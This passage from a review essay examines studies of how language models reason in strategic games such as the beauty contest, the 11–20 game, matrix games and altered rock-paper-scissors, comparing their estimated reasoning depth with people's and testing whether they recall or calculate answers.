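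The paper's formula for the cognitive hierarchy model in the beauty contest also contains a mistake. It has a player at each step guess the average she expects from players at lower steps, without multiplying it by p. Players at every step would then guess 50, and no one could estimate τ from the data. This is probably a misprint, since the text below the formula describes a step-2 player who does multiply by p, and the formula for the next game includes the multipliers. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) gives the same rule with p included. Kader and Lee have published their code, so anyone can check which version they used.

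Even with the right formula, a high τ is weaker evidence of many-step reasoning than it seems. At τ = 4.42, a step-4 player guesses 16.0, whereas a level-4 player guesses 9.9. The estimation also includes players only up to step 4, plus a type that picks the equilibrium. Values such as 4.42 and 7.09 are above 4, so they probably reflect how many answers were at or near 0 more than how many steps the model took.

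### A guessing game with unequal players

Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford designed a two-person guessing game in 2006 that makes steps easier to identify. Each player has her own range of allowed numbers and her own multiplier, and both players know all of these. Each tries to guess as close as possible to her multiplier times the other's guess. If she misses by a distance d, she earns

points = max(0, 200 − d) + max(0, 100 − d/10)

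A guess that hits the target exactly earns 300 points, and the score falls with each unit of distance from the target until it reaches zero. A player therefore has only one best response to any guess by the other player, unlike in the beauty contest, where several numbers may win.

In Kader and Lee's example, player 1 may guess from 100 to 900 and has a multiplier of 0.5. Player 2 may guess from 100 to 500 and has a multiplier of 1.5. Level-0 players guess at random, which averages 500 for player 1 and 300 for player 2. At level 1, player 1 guesses 0.5 × 300 = 150. Player 2's target is 1.5 × 500 = 750, but she can't go above 500, so she guesses 500. At each higher level, a player responds to the other player's guess from one level below.

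| Level | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 300 |
| 1 | 150 | 500 |
| 2 | 250 | 225 |
| 3 | 112.5 | 375 |
| 4 | 187.5 | 168.75 |
| Equilibrium | 100 | 150 |

The numbers go up and down instead of falling steadily, so a player who just prefers low numbers won't look like a deep reasoner. Costa-Gomes and Crawford used 16 such games with different ranges and multipliers. Kader and Lee had each model play all 16 in order, without feedback, and repeated this 100 times.

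Kader and Lee left GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash out of the comparison because both gave wrong answers almost every time when asked for the best reply to a known guess. Their errors came from the calculation itself, not from their beliefs about the opponent. Without them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the only standard model in the comparison.

The table gives τ for this game and for two versions of the 11–20 game, with 95% intervals in brackets for the first two.

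| Player | Two-person guessing game | 11–20 game | 11–20 game, equal cost below 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 2.84 (1.78–4.08) | 1.21 (1.11–1.31) | 1.60 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking | 1.94 (1.29–2.91) | 0.00 (0.00–0.70) | 1.64 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.51 (0.68–2.51) | 1.00 (1.00–1.22) | 1.89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.69 (0.00–1.43) | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) | 0.00 |
| GPT-4 | not tested | 0.91 (0.86–0.97) | 1.00 |
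| Gemini 1.5 Flash | not tested | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) | 0.00 |
| People | 1.78 (0.81–3.00) | 3.14 (2.17–3.65) | 2.45 |

In the guessing game, o1's estimated depth of reasoning is about one step above that of Costa-Gomes and Crawford's 88 subjects, but the intervals around the two estimates overlap widely. The estimates for Claude 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking are close to those for people. The models compare better with people on a simpler measure, how often each gave the equilibrium answer. In 12 of the 16 games, o1 gave it more often than people did. Claude 4 did so in 10 games, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 3.

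### The 11–20 game

The order reverses in the 11–20 game. Arad and Rubinstein's students mostly asked for 17 or 18, two or three steps below 20. Most of the models, including o1 and Claude 4, the strongest in the beauty contest, stayed at or near 20 or gave answers that fit no level. The level-k estimates put only Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking at a level similar to or higher than people's, but its τ is 1.00, against 3.14 for people.

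The two measures differ because Gemini's answers fall into separate groups, some near 20 and some several steps lower. The cognitive hierarchy model can only fit a single group that thins out on both sides, so it gives a low average.

The rule that Kader and Lee print for this game has a more basic problem. A player at each step takes the average request she expects, rounds it, and asks for one less, but the bonus goes to a player who asks for exactly one less than the opponent's actual request. If half the opponents ask for 20 and half for 18, the rule gives 18, which earns no bonus and pays 18, while asking for 19 would pay 29 on average. At τ = 3.14, the rule has step-3 players ask for 18 when 17 would pay them most. Explaining a group in which 17 is common therefore takes more steps under this rule, which may be why Kader and Lee's estimate is 3.14 when Arad and Rubinstein's, from the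 same students, is 2.36. The human lead over the models in τ may be exaggerated, but it doesn't disappear, because people are also ahead of o1 and GPT-4 in the raw requests.

Staying at 20 is at most a small mistake. Against those students, a sure 20 was worth only three shekels less than the best request, and the prompt asked the models to choose what they liked most. In the version where every request below 20 costs the same, o1 and both Claude models made lower requests, as a player would if the extra cost had been holding them back. The students in Tel Aviv had not taken more steps in that version.

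Across all these games, o1's τ ranges from 0.95 to 7.09 and Claude 4's from 0.00 to 4.00. People also vary from game to game. In *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026), the same people played a beauty contest and an 11–20 game, and the levels implied by their choices were essentially uncorrelated (−0.02). The messages they wrote to teammates were somewhat consistent between the games, so people may have a stable tendency that isn't visible in their choices. But a τ from one game poorly predicts how many steps a person or a model will take in another.

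### Depth in matrix games

Two other studies use matrix games, in which a small table lists both players' payoffs for every combination of choices. Jia, Yuan and colleagues, in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, a paper for the NeurIPS conference of 2025, tested 22 models on 13 such games, with 30 answers per game. Their statistical model adds random error to the cognitive hierarchy. A player at step k chooses each option with a probability proportional to

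e^(γ × k × expected payoff)

where γ (gamma) measures how precisely players follow their payoffs. A step-0 player chooses at random, and players at higher steps both think further ahead and make fewer errors. Jia and colleagues estimated τ and γ separately for each game.

| Model | Competitive | Cooperation | Prisoner's dilemma | Sequential | Bayesian (equal odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 4.74 | 2.80 | 0.14 | 2.85 | 4.23 |
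| o3-mini | 1.31 | 3.55 | 3.35 | 0.64 | 4.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.08 | 3.55 | 2.72 | 0.52 | 4.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 1.40 | 0.88 | 1.30 |
| GPT-4o | 1.54 | 0.60 | 1.67 | 0.22 | 1.97 |
| Granite 3.1 MoE (3B) | 1.10 | 3.40 | 3.90 | 1.56 | 2.12 |

The first three are reasoning models, and each had the highest τ, alone or tied, in at least five of the 13 games. But Granite 3.1 MoE, a small standard model from IBM, had the highest τ in the basic prisoner's dilemma.

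These numbers need even more caution than Kader and Lee's. In a game with two options, 30 answers give a single percentage for each player's role, and the method has to estimate two parameters from that. Five models scored exactly 4.225 in both Bayesian games, where players are unsure which of two payoff tables applies, probably because they gave the same answer every time and the estimate ran up to some limit. In the tables printed for those games, one option gives each player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so a model could choose it every time without thinking about the other player.

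In the prisoner's dilemma, a low τ may reflect a preference for cooperation rather than poor reasoning. Each player always earns more by betraying the other, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both betray. A model that cooperates because it prefers the joint outcome would get a low τ. That may be why o1 scored 0.14 in this game and 4.74 in the competitive game.

An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (2025), compares models with people in one game, which economists had already used to distinguish levels of reasoning. Seventeen models scored above the human subjects, who ranked in the middle. The count includes some models given an added instruction to reason step by step.

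*CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested only standard models, so it is useful as a baseline. Six models played 15 matrix games, with 30 rounds for each pair of opponents. The study estimated the models' levels of reasoning instead of counting their winnings, because a better player can earn less. In one of the games, a player who chooses at random gains 2/3 of a point on average, while an opponent who plays the equilibrium strategy loses 1/6 of a point on average.

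| Model | Average level (level-k) | Average level (cognitive hierarchy) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.13 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.05 | 1.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Qwen-max | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

All six models average roughly 0.5 to 1.25 steps. These values are not comparable with a τ of 4.42 in the beauty contest, because this estimation allows no level above 3. The ranking also depends on the method, with Llama first under the level-k model and third under the cognitive hierarchy model.

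### Giving the same model more room to think

GPT-4 and o1 differ in age, training data and probably size, as well as in reasoning. A cleaner test uses one model and varies only how much it reasons.

Comparing DeepSeek's models comes close to isolating the effect of reasoning training, because the company built R1, its reasoning model, on the same base model as V3. Jia and colleagues found that R1 had a higher τ than V3 in 10 of the 13 games, often by two steps or more. This is better evidence for an effect of reasoning training than any comparison in Kader and Lee's study, even if the individual estimates are rough.

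DeepSeek also trained smaller models on text that R1 had written, a method called distillation. The distilled version of Llama 8B scored higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in four games and lower in seven. Copying a strong model's reasoning apparently didn't teach a small model to reason as deeply.

Asking a model to reason step by step is a weaker change than training it to do so. In an earlier version of their paper, Jia and colleagues reported τ for 13 models with and without this instruction. In the basic competitive game, Claude 3 Opus rose from 1.13 to 4.26, while GPT-4o fell from 1.54 to 0.51. But across all the games, GPT-4o's τ rose in nine of 13, and Claude 3 Opus's fell in nine of the 12 that gave a usable estimate. Jia and colleagues conclude that the instruction helps mainly where a model starts from a low τ. Random error would produce the same pattern, because an unusually low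 first estimate tends to be followed by a higher one.

Liu and colleagues also had each model discuss the game with a second copy of itself before choosing, in two rounds of questions and answers. The discussion lowered the average level of five of the six models under both methods, and GPT-4o's level-k average fell from 1.10 to 0.60. Only DeepSeek-V3 improved. The extra text evidently did not have the same effect as reasoning that a model has been trained to do.

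In the conference version of their paper, Jia and colleagues also examined the reasoning that o1, o3-mini and R1 wrote in three of the games, and found that longer reasoning did not consistently lead to better decisions. But the experimenters didn't set the length. A model may write more when it is confused, so longer reasoning could accompany poor choices even if extra thinking helps.

Another test is whether reasoning models predict a particular opponent better, which is the purpose of thinking ahead. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, had models play rock-paper-scissors against two simple programs. The first repeats its move after a win and, after a loss, switches to the move that just beat it. The second repeats its move after a loss and, after a win, switches to the move it just beat. A player who spots the rule can predict the program's next move after any win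 or loss. The table gives the average lead in points over each program.

| Player | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.0 | −23.3 |
| o1 | 24.0 | −8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −8.7 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.3 | −52.7 |
| Claude 3.5 | 2.7 | −7.3 |
| Claude 3.7 with extended thinking | 18.0 | 13.3 |
| People | 6.3 | 24.7 |

The reasoning model did better than its standard counterpart in four of the six comparisons. V3 lost to both programs. R1 beat the first but lost to the second by more than three times V3's margin. None of the models did as well as people against the second program.

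Reasoning models with an adjustable thinking budget would allow a more direct test. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026), a theoretical paper without new experiments, proposes that limits on how much computation these models may use and how much text they can process at once restrict how many steps ahead they think. If so, the same model should think more steps ahead as its budget grows, at least in a game it has to work out for itself.

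## Is the play reasoned out or recalled from training data?

The beauty contest and its solution appear in textbooks, news articles and many web pages, often alongside the numbers that people tend to choose. Developers train language models on this kind of text. A model that answers 0 or 22 may therefore have worked the number out or may be repeating it from its training data, and you can't tell which from the answer alone.

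Some kinds of recall are harmless. A model that remembers the method and multiplies 50 by whatever p the prompt gives is reasoning much like a student who learned the method in class. A model that remembers that students' guesses average about 37 and picks two thirds of that is playing well. But a model that remembers only the final number will fail once the game changes, and its answer is no evidence of how many steps ahead it can think.

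Kader and Lee suspected this last kind of recall when most of their models failed at p = 4/3, where guesses should rise instead of fall. Other researchers have tested for it more directly, using a game that models are less likely to know, familiar games with changed payoffs, and entirely new games.

### A game that the models could not recite

For *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) chose the 11–20 game because it is simple and much less famous than the beauty contest. Between February and April 2024, they gave each of eight models the rules in 1,000 separate sessions. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, and four Llama models from Meta.

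Most of the models requested 20 or 19, which correspond to zero steps and one step of reasoning. Arad and Rubinstein's students most often requested 17, which corresponds to three steps. GPT-4 requested 19 every time. GPT-4o, which Gao and colleagues added later, apparently did the same, because its measured distance from the students' answers is identical to GPT-4's. GPT-3.5 was the exception, with requests that varied widely and averaged 15.5.

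Gao and colleagues also ran Arad and Rubinstein's two variants of the game. In one, every request below 20 costs the player the same amount. In the other, a player who requests 20 gets a bonus if the opponent requests 11. The table shows each model's average request and, for comparison, how many students requested 19.

| Version | Students asking for 19 | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-3.5 |
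|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12% | 19.00 | 19.01 | 19.99 | 15.51 |
| Equal cost below 20 | 40% | 19.00 | 19.00 | 19.00 | 19.00 |
| 20 wins against 11 | 47% | 19.00 | 19.06 | 19.46 | 15.34 |

GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus gave almost the same answer in all three versions, whereas the students moved toward 19 in both variants. GPT-4's answer fits people better in the variants only because of that shift. A researcher who had run only the equal-cost version would have found GPT-4's request very ordinary. Gao and colleagues write that people's choices did not change significantly in that version, but this is inconsistent with the students' figures.

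A model's play can also change when the prompt stays the same. When Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment in October 2024, Claude 3 Sonnet's average request in the original game had fallen from 19.99 to 19.03. The model had gone from nearly always asking for 20 to nearly always asking for 19, a difference of one level of reasoning.

To test recall, Gao and colleagues asked each model 100 times for the instructions of the 11–20 game and of the beauty contest, giving only the games' names. The models described the beauty contest correctly 75% to 100% of the time. Only Claude 3 Sonnet ever described the 11–20 game correctly, about 3% of the time. The researchers suggest that models may look human in the classic games because they are repeating their training data.

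This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Gao and colleagues did not have their eight models play the beauty contest. They relied on earlier studies for the claim that models match or exceed people in it, but one of those studies, Lu's, concluded that models reason less deeply than people. A model's ability to recite a game's rules also doesn't show that its choice comes from memory. In Kader and Lee's study, o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet did far better in the beauty contest than in the 11–20 game, but memory need not be the reason, because a player gives up very little by staying at 20 in the second game.

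Some models also misread the rules. Both Claude 3 models sometimes explained a request of 20 by saying that it would win the bonus against 19, which gets the rule backwards. GPT-3.5 explained a request of 12 by saying that 32 shekels was the most it could receive, when the maximum is 39. Its average request of 15.5 would count as four or five steps of reasoning, more than almost any student took, but explanations like this one suggest that it was confused about the rules. Models don't always explain their choices accurately, but an unfamiliar game clearly tests whether they understand the rules as well as how many steps they reason.

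### Familiar games with new payoffs

A model that has memorized a solution should keep giving it after the payoffs change. Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction with rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They had Claude 3.5, 3.7 and 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large, all released between July 2024 and May 2025, play repeated rounds against other language-model players and simple programs.

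In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth one point and the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. Georgousis and colleagues tripled the stake whenever Rock meets Paper. If an opponent plays Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities r, p and s, the three moves now earn on average

Rock: s − 3p

Paper: 3r − s

Scissors: p − r

In equilibrium all three moves must earn zero on average, so r = p and s = 3r. That gives 20% Rock, 20% Paper and 60% Scissors. The answer is hard to guess because the extra weight goes to Scissors, the only move not in the tripled pairing of Rock and Paper. A player who chooses each move a third of the time loses an average of 2/3 of a point per round to an opponent who always plays Paper.

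Many of the models played each move about a third of the time, as they would if they had memorized the old solution. But a model could also notice that this solution no longer applies and get the algebra wrong. The stronger models adapted better and scored more against predictable programs. Georgousis and colleagues also point to total scores near zero, but these are weaker evidence. One player's gain is the other's loss, so two copies of the same model should average zero however badly they play. A player who uses each move a third of the time also averages zero against an opponent at the new equilibrium.

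The researchers also changed the names of the moves without changing the payoffs, for example by reversing the rules so that Scissors beats Rock. The stronger models played about as well as before, while Mistral Large and, to a lesser extent, DeepSeek-R1 became more erratic. So at least some of the weaker models' play depended on the familiar names.

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players earned 4 points per round if they cooperated and 2 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 6 and the other player earned 1. Georgousis and colleagues then substituted the payoffs of the stag hunt, in which cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator. Many models cooperated under the new payoffs. But Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7 and Llama 3.3 had already cooperated in all 16 rounds of the original game when playing against the same model, so they could do well in the new game without adapting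 to the new payoffs. Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1, which had often defected in the original, stayed cautious. The altered rock-paper-scissors game is a better test because the old behaviour is wrong under its new rules.

### Random payoff tables

A game with random payoffs has no published solution for a model to recall. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) filled payoff tables with random whole numbers from −9 to 9. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and whatever the first wins the second loses. The researchers asked Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, how often each player should choose each option in equilibrium.

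An answer counted as a success if a player could gain, on average, less than 10% of the game's payoff range by switching to a best response. The model had four attempts at each game, and only the best one counted. The table compares the model with two simple rules and with the same model after training on solved 2×2 and 3×3 games.

| Size | Qwen3.5-9B | Every option equally often | Option with the best worst case | Qwen3.5-9B after training |
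|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 34% | 18% | 72% | 100% |
| 3×3 | 18% | 4% | 74% | 97% |
| 5×5 | 2% | 4% | 28% | 61% |
| 7×7 | 0% | 4% | 10% | 32% |

Nie and colleagues say the untrained model has perfect accuracy on textbook games, though they print no scores for these. They conclude that it was recalling the solutions. Showing it three solved examples cut its success on 2×2 tables from 34% to 10%. They think it was matching templates instead of calculating.

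The games in this comparison differ in difficulty as well as familiarity. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player only has to notice that one option always has the higher payoff. About a third of random 2×2 tables have no equilibrium in which each player sticks to a single option, so a player has to work out how often to choose each one, and larger tables require this more often. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though, because picking the option with the best worst-case payoff takes almost no calculation and succeeded twice as often on 2×2 tables.

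A more serious limitation is that the model had to answer with only probabilities in a fixed format, so it couldn't write out any working, which is the main thing that reasoning models do differently. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, gave a usable answer only 8% of the time, and Nie and colleagues rightly don't treat its score as a measure of reasoning. Their result shows that a small model can't solve unfamiliar games when it has to answer immediately. It doesn't show what a larger model could do if it could write out its working first.

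The trained model solved 61% of 5×5 tables, although its training had included only 2×2 and 3×3 ones. Shuffling the rows and columns had little effect on the quality of its answers. It also solved 95% of 12×12 tables in which nine rows and nine columns were never worth playing, leaving a 3×3 game, but only about 1% of fully random 12×12 tables. It had evidently learned to ignore bad options, which is the first step of the elimination argument in the beauty contest.

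Researchers have also begun to generate whole games. Shadarevian, Ghods and Kotawala (*GENSTRAT*, 2026) argue that models may soon reach the maximum score on the fixed set of classic games, and that a good score on those games doesn't reliably predict how a model will act in a real market.

### A new game for every step

A new game avoids the problem of recall from training data, but it doesn't necessarily measure how deeply a model reasons. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) add the requirement that each level of reasoning, from level 0 to the deepest level being tested, must lead to a different move. If two levels lead to the same move, the experimenter can't tell them apart.

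A simple division game does not meet this condition. Two players each claim part of a shared pool. Both get what they claim if the claims fit within the pool, and nothing if they don't. Suppose the pool is ten books and a level-0 player claims six. A level-1 player claims the remaining four. A level-2 player expects a claim of four, so she claims six, as the level-0 player did. Other researchers had used a version of this game to measure how deeply models reason.

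In Zhang and Sarkar's own game, five players form a ring. Each picks a whole number from 1 to 20 and earns that amount. A player earns 10 more if her number is exactly 3 below her left neighbour's, and 3 more if it is exactly 7 above her right neighbour's. A level-0 player picks 20, and a player at any higher level expects both neighbours to be one level below her.

| Level | Number she expects | Her best number | What it would earn |
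|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 17 | 27 |
| 2 | 17 | 14 | 24 |
| 3 | 14 | 11 | 21 |
| 4 | 11 | 18 | 21 |
| 5 | 18 | 15 | 25 |
| 6 | 15 | 12 | 22 |
| 7 | 12 | 19 | 22 |
| 8 | 19 | 16 | 26 |
| 9 | 16 | 13 | 23 |

The first three steps each lower the number by 3, but the fourth raises it to 18. If both neighbours pick 11, undercutting them with 8 earns 18, picking 20 earns 20 with no bonus, and picking 18 earns 21, including the smaller bonus. A model that just kept subtracting 3 would wrongly answer 8. Zhang and Sarkar leave out level 10 because the best number there is 20 again, which makes it indistinguishable from level 0.

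They also adapted three known games:

- In their 11–20 game, players request 50 to 70. Asking for exactly 2 less than the opponent earns 24 extra, and asking for 1 less earns 8 extra. The sequence is 70, 68, 66 and so on down to 50.
- In the all-pay auction, players bid from 0 to 10 for a prize worth 12, and both pay their bids whoever wins. A tie splits the prize. The sequence is 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10.
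- In the Nash demand game, players each demand part of 20. If the demands fit, both receive them. If not, the lower demand earns 80% of its amount and the other earns nothing. The sequence runs from 20 down to 11, and then jumps to 9.

In these three games, a model can get nearly every answer by finding the first step and repeating it. Only the ring game reliably distinguishes models that use this shortcut from models that work through each level.

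### Models that know the opponent's level

Zhang and Sarkar tested four models from 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In the first condition, the prompt gives the opponent's level, from 0 to 9, and the right move is one level above that. Each model played each opponent 20 times per game. The table shows how often each model made the right move and, in brackets, how often its move was within one level of the right one.

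| Model | 11–20 (adapted) | All-pay auction | Nash demand | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0% (99.0%) | 54.0% (100.0%) | 49.0% (91.0%) | 41.1% (97.8%) |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0% (95.5%) | 92.5% (100.0%) | 83.5% (94.0%) | 86.0% (98.3%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5% (96.5%) | 87.5% (95.5%) | 88.0% (89.5%) | 71.1% (80.6%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.5% (99.5%) | 91.0% (100.0%) | 86.5% (89.0%) | 86.7% (89.4%) |

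The ring results are the strongest evidence in this literature that models can calculate these steps. Qwen and DeepSeek were right in more than 85% of trials, even though nobody had published the game, a random guess would be right 5% of the time, and the obvious shortcut fails from the fourth step on.

At the deeper levels, Sonnet usually stopped one step short of the right answer. Zhang and Sarkar checked the sequences that the models wrote while reasoning and found that Sonnet's individual steps were right but too few. The answer one step short is the move the opponent would make, so Sonnet may have worked out the opponent's move correctly and then played it instead of replying to it.

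Two features of the design make it hard to say why. The prompt describes the lowest four levels in words, such as "a basic strategic thinker", and names the higher ones by number. Sonnet began to fall short at about the point where the wording changes, so the cause could be the wording or the depth. Zhang and Sarkar also requested a reasoning mode for Qwen and Gemma but left Sonnet and DeepSeek on their providers' default settings, so the four models may not have had the same chance to reason.

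A second language model, Claude Opus 4.8, read each model's written reasoning and recorded which move that model expected from its opponent, without seeing the opponent's level or the model's final move. The expected move and the model's own move nearly always implied the same depth of reasoning. We would expect this if the models calculated their moves, although it can't prove that the written reasoning produced them.

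These results are good evidence that recent models do more than repeat known answers. But the task is easier than a beauty contest in one important way, because the prompt tells the model how many steps to take. A model that can take ten steps when told to may still take only one or two when it has to judge an opponent for itself.

### Models that see only past moves

In the second condition, the prompt said nothing about the opponent's level, and the models could look up 30 of its past moves instead. A program generated these moves with some random error, choosing each one with a probability proportional to

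e^(λ × rescaled payoff)

where the payoff runs from 0 for the worst move to 1 for the best, and a higher λ (lambda) means fewer errors. Zhang and Sarkar used values of 1, 3 and 10. Accuracy fell when the moves were noisier, and the table gives the results for 10, the most orderly history.

| Model | 11–20 (adapted) | All-pay auction | Nash demand | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.0% | 14.0% | 2.0% | 61.1% |
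| Qwen 3.6 27B | 90.5% | 10.0% | 1.0% | 64.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 90.0% | 14.0% | 2.5% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.5% | 18.0% | 0.5% | 55.0% |

Zhang and Sarkar conclude that models are much worse at inferring an opponent's depth of reasoning from its play than at reasoning about a depth they are told. However, the scoring ignores the opponent's errors, which in some games change which move is best. The scores in the Nash demand game suggest near-total failure, but they may be misleading for this reason.

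In the Nash demand game, for example, a level-1 opponent's intended demand is 19, so the scoring counts only 18 as correct. But under the formula, the opponent demands 19 only about 41% of the time, and most of its other demands are slightly lower. A demand of 18 earns 14.4 when the opponent demands 19 and almost always nothing otherwise, so it averages about 5.9. A demand of 15 would average about 10.5. A model that chose 15 would therefore earn more on average than one that chose 18, but its answer would be too far from 18 to count even as within one level.

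The all-pay auction has a milder version of the same problem. Against a level-1 opponent, the scoring counts only a bid of 2 as correct. But a bid of 3 earns more on average, about 8.1 compared with 7.4, because it also beats the opponent's occasional bids of 2. Between 78% and 90% of the models' bids were within one level of the scored answer, as we would expect if they were sensibly bidding a little more.

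In the adapted 11–20 game, the opponent departs from its intended request much less often. A level-1 opponent makes its intended request of 68 about 96% of the time, so the scored answer is the best reply, and the models found it easily. At the deepest level, the opponent's intended request is 52 and the scored answer is 50, which is not the best reply. A model that asks for 70 is certain to get it, so 50 is the better request only if the opponent asks for 52 more than five times in six, and it does so about three times in four. The four models asked for 70 in 64 of these 80 trials. Zhang and Sarkar describe this as falling back on the level-0 move, but 70 was a better choice than the answer they scored as correct.

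We therefore can't tell from the accuracy figures whether the models misread their opponents or replied sensibly to noisy ones. The same doubt applies to Zhang and Sarkar's finding that all four models were more accurate in trials where they wrote that the opponent was reasoning about the model's own choice. Sonnet's accuracy was 40.3% with such a statement and 19.3% without. But Sonnet made these statements in only 6% of trials, against 65.7% for DeepSeek, and still had slightly higher overall accuracy, so making them can't be essential to accuracy. Zhang and Sarkar have released their logs, so anyone could rescore the trials by what each move would have earned against the history that the model saw.

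## What do models believe about the other players?

In a beauty contest, a player's best guess depends on the average she expects from everyone else. If we assume she picked her best guess, we can use it to work out the average she expected. Researchers have collected thousands of guesses from language models playing against opponents described as students, game theorists, angry people or other AI models. The same calculation gives a rough idea of what numbers the models expect from each group, which is all we mean by a belief here.

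### From a guess to an expected average

The formula for the guess that hits the target exactly also works in reverse. In a group of n players, a player who guesses x and aims for the target expects

average of the others = x(n − p) / (p(n − 1))

With 18 players and p = 2/3, a player whose guess is a best response expects the others to average 1.53 times that guess. Against Nagel's students, Gemini 1.5 Flash's average guess of 9.82 implies that it expected the others to average 15.0, and GPT-4o's 21.16 implies 32.4. The students actually averaged 36.73, so GPT-4o's expectation was about 4 points too low and Gemini's about 22. Gemini's guess was therefore further from winning than GPT-4o's, although it was closer to equilibrium.

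All this assumes that the model best-responds to some expectation, and sometimes it clearly doesn't. Llama 3.1 8B's average guess at p = 1/2 was 42.14, which would be a best response only if it expected students to average 87. Much more likely, it wasn't responding to any particular expectation.

The formula also assumes that a player aims for the target itself, but a player only has to be closer to it than anyone else. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reasoned that many of its 23 opponents might stop at 15, and it chose 14 to undercut them. If they had all picked 15, the target would have been about 10 and 14 would have won. Yet the formula gives an expected average of 21 for that choice. The exact figures therefore deserve little weight, and how they change with different opponents is more useful.

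### Students, game theorists and angry people

Alekseenko and colleagues varied the opponents in nine more scenarios. Two of them have 18 players and p = 2/3, and differ only in whether the players are first-year students or the audience of a game theory conference. The table gives each model's average guess and, in brackets, the average guess this implies for the other players.

| Player | First-year students | Game theorists |
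|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.70 (36.2) | 5.90 (9.0) |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.64 (34.6) | 4.10 (6.3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.78 (34.8) | 7.40 (11.3) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 13.50 (20.6) | 2.74 (4.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.82 (64.0) | 37.76 (57.8) |
| What the real group averaged | 29.31 | 18.98 |

Four of the models overestimated the game theorists, in line with Alekseenko and colleagues' general conclusion. But GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude underestimated the first-year students, and guessed about four points above the best guess of 19.2. These three models overestimated the difference between the groups. Their guesses implied a gap of 24 to 28 points between the two averages, when the real gap was 10 points.

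The models also misjudged which group of students would guess higher. The first-year students guessed lower than Nagel's students, but the same three models' guesses imply averages of about 35 for the first-year students and 27 to 32 for Nagel's.

The other seven scenarios describe the opponents either by their mood or by their scores on the cognitive reflection test, a short quiz in which the obvious answers are wrong. The table shows average guesses from games with 24 players and p = 2/3 for the quiz-score scenarios, and from games with three players and p = 0.7 for the mood scenarios.

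| Model | High scores | Low scores | Neutral | Angry | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.54 | 28.94 | 22.20 | 32.04 | 30.96 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.50 | 24.20 | 21.66 | 33.20 | 21.18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.74 | 41.94 | 18.76 | 46.70 | 23.08 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.54 | 18.86 | 7.20 | 24.10 | 25.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.46 | 41.06 | 37.02 | 38.38 | 38.36 |

Every model except Llama guessed much lower against people with high scores, and did so again when Alekseenko and colleagues repeated the comparison at p = 1/2. The same four models guessed 10 to 28 points higher against angry people than against people in a neutral mood. These changes match the direction of the human results, since people with high scores choose lower numbers and angry people choose higher numbers. Sadness made little difference to people's choices in the original experiment, but Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude raised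 their guesses against sad opponents, Gemini by almost 19 points.

The prompt describes the model as a member of the same group as its opponents, so its guesses don't necessarily show that it has sensible beliefs about different kinds of people. When the opponents are described as angry, so is the model. It may be guessing high because it expects angry people to guess high, or because it is playing an angry person.

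Role-play seems to be at least part of the answer, judging by Claude's numbers. A best-responding player who guesses 46.70 in the three-player game expects the other two to average 77. Random picks would average only 50, making the best guess 30. It is hard to see why anger would make people guess so far above chance. Claude's written reasoning in one run also reads like role-play. Claude begins "As someone with a low cognitive reflection test score", says it will go with its first instinct, works out that two thirds of 50 is about 33, and settles on 35 to avoid overthinking it.

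Alekseenko and colleagues described the model this way because a model, unlike a person at a game theory conference, has to be told who it is. But the prompt could describe the model and its opponents separately, for example by telling the model that it has a high score and is playing people with low scores. Comparing all four combinations of high and low scores would show how much of the change comes from each description.

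### Humans, other models and "AI models like you"

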